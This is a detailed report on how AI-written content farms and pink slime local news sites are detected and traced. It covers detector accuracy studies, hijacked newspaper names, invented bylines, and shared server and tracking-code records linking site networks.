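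Epoch AI tested newer versions, available in June 2026, on 495 passages that 99 authors wrote before ChatGPT's release. Three recent models then wrote passages on similar subjects, either from a simple request or by imitating a particular author.

| Errors | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged as AI, out of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| AI passages missed, simple request, out of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
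| AI passages missed, imitating an author, out of 297 | 30 | 32 | 53 |

Epoch AI tested the detector Pangram on 495 human-written passages from blogs, fiction and scientific papers. Pangram flagged none of them as AI-written, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent. It missed a quarter of the AI-written imitations of scientific papers but only 4 of 99 imitations of blog posts. Epoch AI did not test news articles, which are probably closer to blog posts.

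Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on a benchmark of 400 texts, but both did much worse on articles from actual AI sites. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, took 15 recent articles from each of seven sites that journalists and experts had identified as AI-generated. Pangram missed 31.4 per cent of the 105 articles and GPTZero about 30 per cent. The two tools disagreed on 19 articles.

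Allaham and Diakopoulos could not check their assumption that every article on the seven sites was AI-written. Content farms also republish stolen articles, which a detector is right to label as human. About 30 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the miss rate, at least for these sites.

### New models and edited text

A classifier learns to detect text from the models in its training data, but the models in use change every few months. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. They trained detectors, each set to flag 1 per cent of human-written abstracts, and tested them on text from model versions released after those in the training data.

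The typical detector trained on a company's earlier models caught 95 per cent of rewrites by a new version. But detectors trained on OpenAI's earlier models caught only 26.6 per cent of rewrites by GPT-5, and those trained on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8 per cent of rewrites by Muse-Glimmer. These two versions had changed most in vocabulary from their predecessors.

A single detector trained on all 23 versions still missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 specialised detectors together caught nearly all the machine-written text, but they also wrongly flagged 11.9 per cent of the human abstracts, because each detector added its own false positives.

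Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram, which wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. The share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5 per cent for GPT-5 to 79.8 per cent for Muse-Glimmer. Pangram has since replaced the version they used. Detectors may do better on news, because scientific prose is hard for them, but the variation between models matters for anyone tracking a network over time. If the flagged share of the network's articles falls sharply, the operator may have hired writers or may only have changed models.

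Rewriting software can make AI-generated text harder to detect. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that GPTZero detected 94 per cent of texts by the Chinese model DeepSeek, 82 per cent after ordinary paraphrasing, and 52 per cent after paraphrasing meant to sound human. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that Pangram remained effective against one rewriting tool. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a different tool was used on scholarly abstracts, Pangram and GPTZero each flagged fewer than 4 per cent of the AI texts.

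Karr and colleagues also tested human-written abstracts that a model had improved. Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of the improved abstracts and GPTZero 38 to 49 per cent. Neither flagged any of the untouched originals from 2013 to 2015. The researchers told the model to rewrite for better prose, which goes further than correcting grammar. Even so, a story that a reporter researches, writes and has a chatbot polish can get the same label as text from a site with no reporters.

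Some detectors offer a "mixed" label for texts that seem part human and part AI, but this label is less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false positives on university application essays from before ChatGPT when only a clear "AI" label counted as a detection. Also counting "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's false-positive rate about tenfold.

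### From error messages to NewsGuard's scan

The first searches for AI content farms needed only a search engine. In 2023 NewsGuard identified 49 sites, each of which had published at least one article containing a chatbot's error message, according to the Philippine news site Rappler. Typical phrases were "as an AI language model" and "my cutoff date in September 2021". These phrases were close to proof that a chatbot had produced the article and nobody had read it before publication.

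Searching for leftover chatbot phrases depends on careless operators and on models that refuse requests or talk about themselves. Models now do this less often, and operators may also have become more careful. None of the 92,000 outputs that Nakajima and Mizuno requested was a refusal, and only 0.4 per cent included chatty additions such as "Here is a rewritten version". Their requests were to rewrite scientific abstracts, which models seldom have reason to refuse, so requests for political articles might produce more refusals. At a rate of 0.4 per cent, a site that published 50 unread articles a day would still print a chatty addition about every five days. An operator who checked the articles would remove it, and the search would find nothing.

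NewsGuard (2026) announced a different system, built with Pangram, on 12 March. Pangram's software scans news sites for AI text, and NewsGuard's analysts then review the results to remove false positives. The three criteria for an AI content farm are substantial AI content, no clear disclosure of it, and authors who appear to be human. NewsGuard now relies on Pangram's tool to assess the first.

The system had identified 3,006 farms by then, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and NewsGuard put the growth at 300 to 500 sites a month. Of the 3,006 farms, 358 belonged to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation whose sites imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe. The Decoder says the real number of Storm-1516 sites is probably much higher.

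By July the total had reached 3,749, according to *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026). That is about 185 more a month, well below the announced rate, unless the July article used an older count.

The March criteria left out a condition that NewsGuard had used before. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's tracking page (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues), required strong evidence that a site published without significant human oversight, such as error messages. The page still listed that condition five days after the announcement. Oversight separates a content farm from a newspaper that uses AI and checks the results, but it is difficult to observe from outside once the error messages are gone. Without the condition, a real local paper that generates much of its copy without disclosing it could meet all three criteria.

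### Manach's French catalogue

Jean-Marc Manach, an investigative journalist at the French online outlet Next.ink, has found far more sites without using detectors. In early 2024, he began receiving Google alerts from news sites that no one seemed to know and whose reporters turned out not to exist. His list held about 75 sites by May 2024 and 1,000 by February 2025. By July 2026, it held more than 15,000 in French and about 1,500 in English.

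The best current detectors do miss machine-written text, but they produce fewer false positives than Manach suggested when he told Jordaan that detectors make too many errors of both kinds. Instead of relying on detectors, Manach combines many small clues, such as the style of the articles, how many an author publishes in a day, who appears in the legal notice, and which other sites share an owner or advertising account.

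Manach's French catalogue and NewsGuard's list measure different things, so the gap between 15,000 and 3,749 does not show how many farms NewsGuard misses. Many of the sites Manach lists exist to supply links that raise other sites in search results. Fewer than 300 publishers launched more than three-quarters of the sites in his catalogue, and about 100 of those publishers run more than 20 sites each. Most of the publishers do it for advertising money.

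### Watermarks and labels

A watermark would make detection more certain if AI companies used one. While the model writes, the software uses a secret key to sort the possible next words into two groups and slightly favours one group. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. An unwatermarked 200-word passage would contain about 100 of them, give or take 7, so 130 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The method works only on models whose makers have built it in, so operators can avoid it by choosing freely downloadable models without a watermark. Rewording the text also weakens the watermark.

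The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires AI providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable form and publishers to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both duties. Publishers are exempt from disclosure if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, so a missing label does not by itself show that a site broke the law. Manach says none of the French sites disclose their use of AI, and Next.ink has released a browser extension that warns readers when they open one.

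### Genuine newspapers use AI too

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest audit of ordinary newspapers, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram detected some AI use in 9.1 per cent of the articles, labelling 5.2 per cent as AI-generated and 3.9 per cent as mixed.

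Small papers used AI much more than large ones, with a share of 9.3 per cent at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 per cent at larger ones. The share also varied by owner, from below 1 per cent at Hearst's papers to above 15 per cent at those of Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, which own many small papers. Among Advance Publications' weather stories, it was 81 per cent.

Two of the study's co-authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, work at Pangram, which sells the detector the study relies on, but two checks support the result. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, or 0.1 per cent. At that rate, false positives would account for fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged news articles. In a sample of 1,000 articles, half of them flagged by Pangram, GPTZero's labels matched 98 per cent of Pangram's human labels and 78 per cent of its AI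 labels.

The lack of an AI disclosure does not distinguish content farms from newspapers. Russell and colleagues read 200 articles flagged for AI use, from different newspapers, and found that only 7 disclosed it.

Ansari and colleagues found the same trend earlier. They examined about 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024, labeling an article AI-generated only when at least two of three detectors flagged it. After ChatGPT's release, the share of AI-generated opinion articles rose about tenfold at local outlets and more than eightfold at college papers, but less at major outlets. Because a tenfold rise can start from a very small share, the newspaper audit is a better guide to how much AI text readers are likely to see.

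Some AI text also reaches newspapers from outside. Aerts (2026), in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, reports Pangram's finding that 48 per cent of the releases on PR Newswire, the largest US press release service, contained AI text in June 2026. A small paper that reprints a release may publish AI text even if none of its staff used AI. Russell and colleagues noticed the same effect in quotations, apparently because a human reporter had received an AI-written statement.

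### How often a flagged site is a farm

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the sites it flags if farms are rare. Suppose a researcher scans 1,000 local news sites, of which 50 are covert farms. The detector flags 90 per cent of the farms, which is 45 sites. It also flags 20 per cent of the other 950 because they make ordinary use of AI, which is 190 sites. Of the 235 flagged sites, only 45 are farms, or 19 per cent. In general, if b is the base rate of farms, t is the share of farms that the detector flags, and f is the share of other sites it flags, then

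share of flagged sites that are farms = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

The detector may be right that the 190 other sites publish AI text, but that alone does not show that they are fake newspapers.

The published studies measure articles, so the calculation can be repeated for 1,000 articles, 50 of them from farms. The share of farm articles flagged comes from Allaham and Diakopoulos, and the share of newspaper articles flagged comes from Russell and colleagues.

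| What is counted | Flagged at farms | Flagged elsewhere | Farm share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites, invented example | 45 of 50 (90%) | 190 of 950 (20%) | 19% |
| Articles with any AI use, smaller papers | 34 of 50 (69%) | 88 of 950 (9.3%) | 28% |
| Articles labelled fully AI, all papers | 28 of 50 (55%) | 50 of 950 (5.2%) | 36% |
| Articles with any AI use, heavy-use chains | 34 of 50 (69%) | 143 of 950 (15%) | 19% |

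In every row, most of the flagged sites are genuine outlets. The studies used different versions of Pangram, and the 5 per cent base rate is an assumption. If half of the 1,000 sites were farms, about 82 per cent of the sites flagged by the detector in the first row would be farms. A detector is therefore much more useful on a list of already suspicious sites than on every local news site in a state.

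Checking many articles from each site also helps. At the rates in the second row, a detector would flag about 2 of 20 articles from a smaller newspaper and about 14 of 20 from a farm. If articles were independent, about 98 per cent of farms would have at least 10 of the 20 flagged, but fewer than one in 100,000 smaller newspapers would.

Flagged articles tend to cluster at particular newspapers. In the newspaper audit, only 1,453 of the 34,608 writers had any flagged articles, but 68 per cent of Boone Newsmedia's science and technology stories were flagged. A few real newspapers will therefore look like content farms even in a large sample, and an analyst has to check whether they have reporters and an office.

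### Authorship without ownership

If a detector with a low false-positive rate flags most of a site's articles over several months, software almost certainly wrote much of the text. The result does not show whether an editor checked the articles or who gave the instructions. In the newspaper audit, Pangram labelled every article on one site, *Argonaut*, as AI-generated, and the articles carried the names of invented reporters. After the detector drew attention to the site, Russell and colleagues looked for information about its staff and found none.

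Linking sites to a common operator is no easier, since unrelated farms often use the same model, and one operator's sites may get different results if they use different models. The University of Houston classifier has the same limitation. Timing might be a better clue, though none of these studies tested it. If 30 sites went from almost no flagged articles to almost all in the same week, it would be reasonable to suspect a common operator, although a shared supplier of copy could produce the same pattern.

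A negative result doesn't show that a site is legitimate either. A political group that hides its ownership and pays people to write can pass every detector, and so can a site that fills its pages with stolen human reporting.

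## Revived newspaper names and invented reporters

A site whose articles pass every text-based detection test may still have a false name or a false staff list. An investigator can check both by searching older records and contacting the people involved.

Operators get a newspaper's name by taking over a closed paper's web address after its publisher stops paying for it, putting a closed paper's name on a new address, buying a paper that is still publishing, or inventing a name that sounds local. The first two methods create a zombie newspaper, a closed paper whose name or address now belongs to someone else.

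### Lapsed web addresses

Publishers rent web addresses through companies called registrars, usually for a year or more at a time. When a publisher stops paying, the registrar auctions or releases the address, and anyone can take it. Buyers want old addresses because other sites still link to them, and search engines treat such links as a sign of quality.

The *Southwest Journal* covered neighbourhoods in Minneapolis for 31 years and closed at the end of 2020. Its publishers gave the county library copies of their articles and let the web address lapse. By February 2023, the site was publishing advice on raw chicken and a list of bitcoin casino games, according to Twin Cities Business' *Zombie Newspaper Sites Rise from the Grave*. It still had a few of the old articles, now under invented bylines. A contact link led to an email address at Shantel LLC, a Delaware company apparently founded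 by Nebojša Vujinović, a businessman in Belgrade. Vujinović confirmed that he owned the site, and said he had bought it only days earlier and had more than 1,300 sites in total. Kate Knibbs of *Wired* later reported that he had more than 2,000, including the former site of the Hong Kong newspaper *Apple Daily*, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*.

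Vujinović said his sites would never write news, and the *Southwest Journal* site was hardly set up to pass as a working paper, but the *Ashland Daily Tidings* site was. The *Tidings* served a town in southern Oregon from 1876 until its owner, Rosebud Media, closed it in January 2023. The web address went inactive, and a new *Tidings* soon appeared there, listing eight contributors and regularly publishing stories about Oregon. InvestigateWest's *AI slop is already invading Oregon's local journalism*, an investigation by the public broadcaster OPB, found that none of the eight was a reporter working in southern Oregon.

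Bert Etling, a former *Tidings* editor who now runs a non-profit site called Ashland News, had noticed the new version because its articles were rewritten from his reporters' work, with new headlines and wording but closely matching facts and quotations. According to the site, a company called Difference Media had bought the paper in 2021. Rosebud still owned it then, and Difference Media, a Texas company that promotes Christian music, told OPB it owned no newspapers. Rosebud's owner, Steve Saslow, hired lawyers to find the operator. They thought the operator was outside the United States, probably in China, and compared the search to "pursuing a phantom". Saslow gave up. The impostor *Ashland Daily Tidings* was still publishing in late June 2026.

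The *Clayton County Register* in Iowa dated from 1926. In 2020 it merged with *The North Iowa Times* to form the *Times-Register*, and someone else began using its old web address for AI-generated articles about investments. Kennedy recounts in *How a former Iowa newspaper’s name was hijacked to produce AI-generated clickbait* that an investor named Tony Eastin found the site while researching a pharmaceutical stock. Eastin and a friend, Sandeep Abraham, traced it to a server in Germany and a Polish website. In a comment on Kennedy's post, one of the two wrote that they strongly suspected one person and his company in Poland.

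### Reused, purchased and invented names

The *High Peak Reporter*, a local paper in the English Peak District, closed in 1998 after more than a century. In August 2023 residents found a new issue on their doormats. The front page announced a railway upgrade, and other headlines promised more police and investment in skills. *Zombie news* (Dunn, 2023) reports that a Manchester company produced it as promotional material for the local Conservative MP, Robert Largan. A printed revival has no web address to investigate, but the 25-year gap was evidence that this one was false, and a library or an older resident could confirm it.

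A site can also take the name of a paper that still exists. Nieman Lab's *The Daily Digest* (January 2026) summarised The Markup's report on the *California Courier*, a site that uses an established paper's name and does not disclose its apparent Republican ties.

An operator that buys the site of a newspaper that is still publishing gets its real history, readers and archive. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, describe Brown Brothers Media, which bought legitimate news sites and filled them with AI text, plagiarised material and fake writers. The owners say their sites get 50 million page views a month. The journalists were able to name the owners, and a purchase generally gives investigators a good starting point because the seller knows who paid.

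An invented newspaper name needs a plausible place but no history, and sites that use such names often get the place wrong. *A group of AI-generated local news websites is confusing British and American cities* (Tameez, 2026) describes a *London News North* article about a school in Enfield that was becoming apartments for seniors. Enfield is a district of north London, but the story was about Enfield, Connecticut, and seems to have come from a newspaper in that state. A human rewriter would probably have noticed. Software that matches stories to sites by place name will repeat the mistake until someone corrects it, so several such errors across a group of sites may suggest that they use the same system.

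### Checking the history of a name

Two public records help to separate these cases. The Internet Archive keeps dated copies of web pages, which show what a site looked like in earlier years. A web address's registration record shows when its current registration began, and commercial services keep copies of older records.

| Source of the name | Archived pages | Registration history |
|---|---|---|
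| Lapsed address | The real paper, often a gap, then different content | A new start date, or an old one with a new registrar or owner |
| Old name on a new address | Nothing before the revival | A start date long after the paper closed |
| Purchase of a living paper | No gap, but the staff and subjects change | The original start date, sometimes with new owner details |
| Invented name | Nothing before the launch | A recent start date |

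Twin Cities Business used archived pages to check other sites that listed a Shantel email address. One had belonged to the *Missoula Independent*, once Montana's largest weekly, which its owner closed in 2018. Another had belonged to a paper in Washington, Georgia, that had since merged with two neighbours and moved to a new address.

An old domain registration date does not prove that a paper has published continuously. If a registrar auctions an expired domain before releasing it, the buyer usually keeps the original date, and the registration record may show no sign of the sale. A gap in the Internet Archive's copies is also weak evidence that a paper stopped publishing, because the archive copies small sites irregularly. Registration and archive records are most useful together.

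Neither record distinguishes a revived name from an invented one, because both kinds of site start at a new web address. A revived name belonged to an earlier newspaper, so readers can look for it in the Library of Congress directory of American newspapers published since 1690. If a site claims a long history but its title has no entry there, the gap needs an explanation.

Language models do not change any of this evidence. An operator can fill a revived site with fluent, varied articles, but archived pages still show the paper that used to be there.

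### Seven cases from other countries

Revived names have a longer history outside the United States. In *Local News Hijacking*, Lepird and Carley (2025) searched Google Scholar, Google News and X for phrases such as "fake local news" and "hijacked local news" and found seven cases from 2007 to 2024.

| Case | Sites | Old newspaper names | WordPress mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| German papers that had lost their local staff, from 2007 | Not given | Yes | No |
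| Indian campaign aimed at the European Union, from 2010 | 265 | Yes, on most sites | No |
| Sites about Canada run from Romania, 2018 | 12 | No | Yes |
| Chinese public relations firm, sites in 30 countries, 2019 | 123 | No | Yes |
| Russian sites in Israel, 2023 | 3 | No, but they imitated well-known Israeli sites | No |
| Lebanese site aimed at Israelis, 2024 | 1 | No | No |
| Russian sites in four US cities, 2024 | 4 | One, the *Chicago Chronicle* | Yes |

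Lepird and Carley identify three common habits: reviving old papers, sharing the articles on social media, and building the sites with WordPress templates. They describe revived papers in three of the seven cases and WordPress templates in three, with both present only in the Russian sites in US cities. They describe social media sharing in four cases, although they write that all the sites were on social media.

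WordPress is nearly useless as a warning sign because it runs roughly two-fifths of all websites, so finding it in three of seven cases is about what chance would produce. Sharing on social media is no better, because every genuine newspaper does it. Revived names are much rarer among honest sites, so finding one is stronger evidence. But a search for "hijacked local news" was bound to favour cases with revived names, so three out of seven probably overstates how common they are.

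The *Chicago Chronicle* was a real newspaper from 1895 to 1907, decades before the web, so the Russian operators took its name but had no web address to inherit. The German cases fit the pattern of revived names least well, because the names never went out of use. Publishers dismissed local staff and kept the websites running with copied stories and advertisements.

### Whether the reporters exist

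Early pink slime sites rarely named an author. *Signs of Pink Slime News*, from Carnegie Mellon's IDeaS Center, lists missing bylines and "About" pages with no local staff or owners among the signs to look for.

A language model can now write names and biographies for an entire staff in seconds, so a full staff page is no longer good evidence that the reporters exist. Interlochen Public Radio's *Fake News* (2026) reports that Prism News, which uses AI to rewrite other outlets' local reporting in northern Michigan, publishes under the names of nearly 40 journalists, none of them human. *Michigan's newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others' reporting* (Howard, 2026) describes critics' concerns about the network's accuracy. *The rise and fall of an AI-driven 'local news outlet'* (Payne, 2026) reports that the people behind another AI-driven outlet, the *South Florida Standard*, were hard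 to trace.

An investigator can still check whether a reporter exists outside the site. OPB searched social media for the eight people on the *Tidings* page and contacted their former employers. Two appeared to live in South Africa, two were correspondents for the London *Daily Mail*, and two had worked as journalists in southern Oregon. OPB found no trace of another working as a journalist outside the site. Joe Minihane, a British travel writer, had been to Oregon once, on holiday. Minihane and two other journalists told OPB they had not known the site was using their names or images. After OPB began making contact, more than half of the staff disappeared from the page, and other names replaced theirs on existing stories.

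A simple web search does not expose a stolen identity, because the person is real and has a career anyone can look up. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, found a profile of himself on ArchZine, an online magazine owned by a small Bulgarian company, with his photograph, an accurate biography and an email address in his name. In *An AI slop farm stole my identity*, Kayser-Bril (2025) describes how the false articles spread to Google News, then to his profile on Muck Rack, a directory that collects journalists' work automatically, and then to ChatGPT's answers about him. Someone looking for independent confirmation would have found several sources that had all taken their information from the fake. When his lawyers complained, ArchZine replaced his name on the profile with a lawyer's.

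The *Tidings* case shows that contacting the reporter through an address found outside the suspect site is a more reliable check. A journalist whose name an operator has stolen can deny having written the articles. This check is slow, and a real reporter may be too busy to answer. Language models have weakened it only by making it possible for a fake reporter to answer an email convincingly. A former employer or a local official who has met the reporter is harder to fake.

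Sites can also attribute articles to real staff who did not write them. *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?* (Binswanger and Comber-Wilen, 2026) examined websites once connected to local papers that had "seemingly gone rogue". Deck (2026), summarising the report for Nieman Lab, writes that at least three journalists on one New Jersey site had stories on their author pages that they had not written. Checking whether these journalists existed would not have exposed the problem, because they were real and had credible author pages, and only they could identify which articles were not theirs.

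A reporter's output or travel can be implausible for one person. The *Clayton County Register* site credited an article to Emmanuel Ellerbee, who had 30,845 articles under his name. At five articles every working day, those would take nearly 25 years to write. Ten stories from Minihane's first month at the *Tidings* would have required him to travel more than 1,200 miles. A site can easily hide excessive output by adding names, since 120 articles a day is only three each for a staff of 40. Implausible travel is harder to hide because the stories place the reporter at each location.

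Staff portraits used to be easier to check. The face-generating programs that became popular around 2019 put the eyes at nearly the same point in every picture, so an investigator could overlay several portraits and see the eyes line up. Newer image models can produce a face in any pose and setting. A reverse image search can still identify a stolen photograph by finding other copies of it. It finds nothing for a generated face because no earlier copy exists, and it may also find nothing for a real reporter at a small paper.

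Shared bylines can link several sites, but legitimate sites also share them when they run agency stories or belong to the same newspaper chain. An invented reporter with the same name and biography on each site is better evidence, since unrelated operators would rarely make up the same combination. A matching name alone has become less useful because language models tend to give the same few names when asked to invent a person. If the name belongs to a real journalist, two operators may have stolen it separately.

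False bylines do not establish who or what wrote the articles either. Journatic put invented names on stories by human workers in 2012.

### Honest revivals and ordinary sales

Changes of ownership are normal in local news, so an investigator who treated every one as suspicious would accuse many real newspapers. Rosebud bought the *Tidings* from GateHouse Media, a large newspaper chain, in 2017. After Rosebud closed both the *Tidings* and Medford's *Mail Tribune*, EO Media Group, a family-owned company, opened a new Medford paper, the *Rogue Valley Times*. In October 2024 EO Media announced the sale of its papers to Carpenter Media Group, which laid off reporters and editors across the region. Archived pages of those papers would show new owners, shrinking staff lists and sometimes an influx of shared articles, even though no one was deceiving readers.

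An honest revival can resemble a takeover even more closely. If former staff of the *Southwest Journal* had recovered its lapsed address and restarted the paper, the registration record and archive would show the same break. But honest owners can tell readers who they are and when they took over, and they have no reason to put invented bylines on old articles. A false account of the break, such as the *Tidings* site's claim of a purchase in 2021, is much stronger evidence of a takeover than the break itself.

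Honest successors also leave evidence offline. Ashland News sent a print edition to 17,000 mailboxes, and its staff marched in the town's Fourth of July parade. Physical presence shows that someone local can answer questions, but it cannot settle every case, because a political operator can also pay for print, as the *High Peak Reporter* did.

The signal misses deception when ownership doesn't change. An owner who dismisses the reporters and fills the site with undisclosed AI articles keeps the same name, address and registration, much as the German publishers did. An investigator would have to notice the staff leaving. Purchases of papers that are still publishing are hard to classify for the same reason, and may look like any other sale until the new owner's articles appear.

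Proof that a name misleads readers rarely identifies the new owner. In Ashland, the ownership history disproved the site's account of its purchase, but neither OPB nor Saslow's lawyers could name the operator. In Minneapolis, a working contact address identified the operator after archived pages had not. For Clayton County, Eastin and Abraham relied on technical evidence about servers and other sites.

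### What readers notice

Local names work because people use them as a shortcut for deciding what to trust. Peterson, Darr and colleagues, in *Can Americans’ trust in local news be trusted?*, found in survey experiments that people trusted unfamiliar outlets more when the name contained a local reference. When people judged digital sources covering their own community, they trusted unreliable ones that seemed local more than good ones that did not. Presenting a site as a newspaper may add little. In Darr (2023), *How Sticky Is Pink Slime?*, people who saw the same headline from different sources rated a fake local newspaper as less credible than a fake local website, which they found as credible as a real television station. An operator who revives a dead paper may therefore benefit more from how its web address ranks in search results than from how readers respond to its name.

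In June 2021, the Tow Center assigned each of 90 people from 35 states and Washington, DC, to one of 73 pink slime sites that run on Metric Media's technology, without telling them that anyone had questioned the sites' honesty. They visited their site for six days and kept a diary. More than a third had a positive first impression, often because the site looked clean and had no paywall. By the end, over two-thirds had a negative opinion, mainly because the pages were out of date and full of data without context. Even so, a very narrow majority rated the coverage as fair and balanced.

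Roughly two-thirds of the readers did not look for the owner until the researchers asked them to, and many said it had never occurred to them. Most who then looked found only a company name, such as Metric Media, or nothing. None of those who had considered their site trustworthy and fair changed their mind after finding so little. Two readers looked up registration records for sites in the *Record* network, which led them to the US Chamber of Commerce's legal institute. Others noticed missing bylines. A reader in Traverse City called the title *North Michigan News* "a dead giveaway" because locals say "northern Michigan".

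The participants were volunteers, not a representative sample, and the Tow Center does not generalize the figures to the public. The study also predates ChatGPT. A language model can easily correct stale pages, missing bylines and data without context, so readers of a current site would probably have less to object to, though misnamed places and undisclosed owners would remain.

Teaching people to check helps only a little. Kevin DeLuca, a political scientist at Yale, showed participants algorithmically produced sites and traditional news sites, after giving some of them a tip sheet about checking bylines and looking for information on the outlet. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pink slime alert* reports that 46 per cent of those without the sheet preferred the algorithmic site, compared with 41 per cent of those who had it. People did use the tips, but many still preferred the algorithmic site,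 perhaps because it had fewer intrusive advertisements. DeLuca measured preference, and someone can recognise a pink slime site and still prefer to read it. The tips are also less reliable now that an operator can generate bylines and an "About" page.

Few people may ever face this choice on the site itself. Local News Initiative's *As ‘pink slime’ aims to fill local news vacuum, is anyone reading?* (2023) describes a Stanford study of Americans' web browsing around the 2020 election, which found that 3.7 per cent had visited a pink slime site, compared with 36.4 per cent who had visited a local news site. The heaviest reader of pink slime had read ten articles, and nobody had opened the routine stories about petrol prices and professional licences. The figures leave out people who only saw a headline on social media. They see a local-sounding name above a post, but never reach the site,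 where they could check the staff page or notice that the owner's details are missing.

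## Shared servers, tracking codes and registration records

The two men who traced the *Clayton County Register* site towards Poland used servers and related websites, not the articles. Every website needs a registered domain name, a server and, in practice, a security certificate. Most publishers also install software that counts their readers, and all of these leave public records. When one operator sets up many sites from the same accounts, the records match no matter who or what wrote the articles.

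### What the records contain

A domain's registration record lists the registrar and the time of registration to the second. It used to list the owner's name, postal address and email as well. If an operator orders forty domains at once, the registrar's software processes them one after another, so their registration times are almost the same.

Each site sits on a server with a numeric IP address. Browsers find this address by looking up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), and some companies have stored the results of such lookups for years. An investigator can search one of these collections for a site's name, get the server's address, and then list the other sites that have used that address. Operators often put many sites on one server because it is cheaper and makes the sites easier to maintain.

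Tracking codes come from outside services such as Google Analytics. A publisher who opens an account pastes a short piece of code with an identifying number into every page, and Google then reports how many people visit and what they read. Advertising services use similar numbers to work out whom to pay. Anyone can read these numbers in a page's source code. Few publishers would knowingly use a stranger's number, since the stranger would then receive their readership figures or advertising income.

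A security certificate lets a browser open an encrypted connection to a site and confirm that it has reached the right address. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that are missing from public logs, so issuers log nearly all of them, with the time of issue and the addresses covered. The logs exist to expose fraudulent certificates, but they also provide a dated list of new websites. A certificate that covers several addresses is good evidence that one party controlled all of them when requesting it, but that party may be a hosting company, because some hosts have put unrelated customers on one certificate.

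### From one Michigan site to 450

Bengani's first article on the Timpone networks, *Hundreds of ‘pink slime’ local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2019), explains how the Tow Center started with one Metric Media site in Michigan and found 450 sites. Many of the Michigan site's stories came from *Michigan Business Daily*, which had a counterpart in every other state. Bengani entered one of these, *Rhode Island Business Daily*, into RiskIQ, a security tool that recorded the tracking codes on websites.

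The most useful match was a code from New Relic, a service that monitors website performance. RiskIQ found the same code on 138 sites, including *Chicago City Wire*, *Legal Newsline* and Blockshopper, Journatic's old sister site. Registration records showed that Timpone had registered some of these sites.

Bengani looked up all 138 sites in two DNS collections to find other sites on the same servers, checked the new sites' tracking codes in RiskIQ, and repeated the cycle. Using two collections caught more sites because each had gaps in its history. The Tow Center also confirmed matches by hand to keep unrelated sites off the list.

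The 450 sites and the websites of the companies behind them used only about 25 IP addresses. Metric Media's sites in New Mexico, Arizona and Montana shared a server, as expected of a single company, but its Maryland sites shared one with the Illinois titles of LGIS, a supposedly separate company. The company websites of Franklin Archer and The Record shared a server with *Tobacco Newswire*, *FDA Reporter* and the site of Liberty Principles, a conservative political action committee run by Dan Proft, who had also been president of LGIS.

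The sites had more than twenty Google Analytics codes, most of them used by only one network. CJR counts five codes shared across networks, but its breakdown lists six, with three within Metric Media and three among Franklin Archer, LGIS and Locality Labs. One code appeared on Franklin Archer's company website, on LGIS publications, and on specialist titles such as *American Security News* and *Power Newswire*.

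Two other services had a single code each across several companies. One was New Relic, and the other was Quantcast, which measures audiences.

| Marker | What it joined | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Metric Media's Maryland sites and LGIS; the company sites of Franklin Archer and The Record | Franklin Archer's Local News Network, 128 sites with servers of their own |
| Google Analytics codes | Franklin Archer, LGIS and Locality Labs | Metric Media, whose shared codes stayed inside the company |
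| New Relic code | The Record's titles, Metric Media's Maryland sites and most other networks | Most of Metric Media, and a network in Florida |
| Quantcast code | LGIS, The Record and Metric Media | Franklin Archer |

The New Relic code appeared on sites from all five companies, but no single marker appeared on every site. Overlapping markers linked the rest. Most of Metric Media's titles lacked the New Relic code, for example, but Metric Media shared a Quantcast code with LGIS and The Record. One false match in the middle of such a chain would merge two unrelated groups. The Tow Center found several links between most of the companies, so losing one would not break its chain.

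The evidence is weaker for some sites. The Tow Center added 25 specialist and international titles based only on a Locality Labs privacy policy or a shared analytics code. It assigned nine more to Franklin Archer because they closely resembled the company's local sites, although the company did not list them.

### A shared supplier

Timpone gave CJR a different account of the connections, one that would make the five companies a supplier and its customers. He said Locality Labs had used its technology to turn public records into news for large newspaper companies and for start-ups like LGIS.

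That would explain the New Relic code, since a contractor that runs websites for several clients has good reason to monitor them all from one account. It explains the Google Analytics and Quantcast codes less well, because those services report who reads a site and what they read. CJR argues that unrelated publishers would be unlikely to share this information, because it can give a competitor an advantage. But a contractor could collect the data for all its clients and give each one only its own.

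Shared servers and tracking codes can separate a network's own sites from newspapers that only buy its articles, which shared text can't do. The *Houston Chronicle* bought articles from Journatic, but a newspaper that only buys copy has no reason to move to the supplier's server or install its tracking codes.

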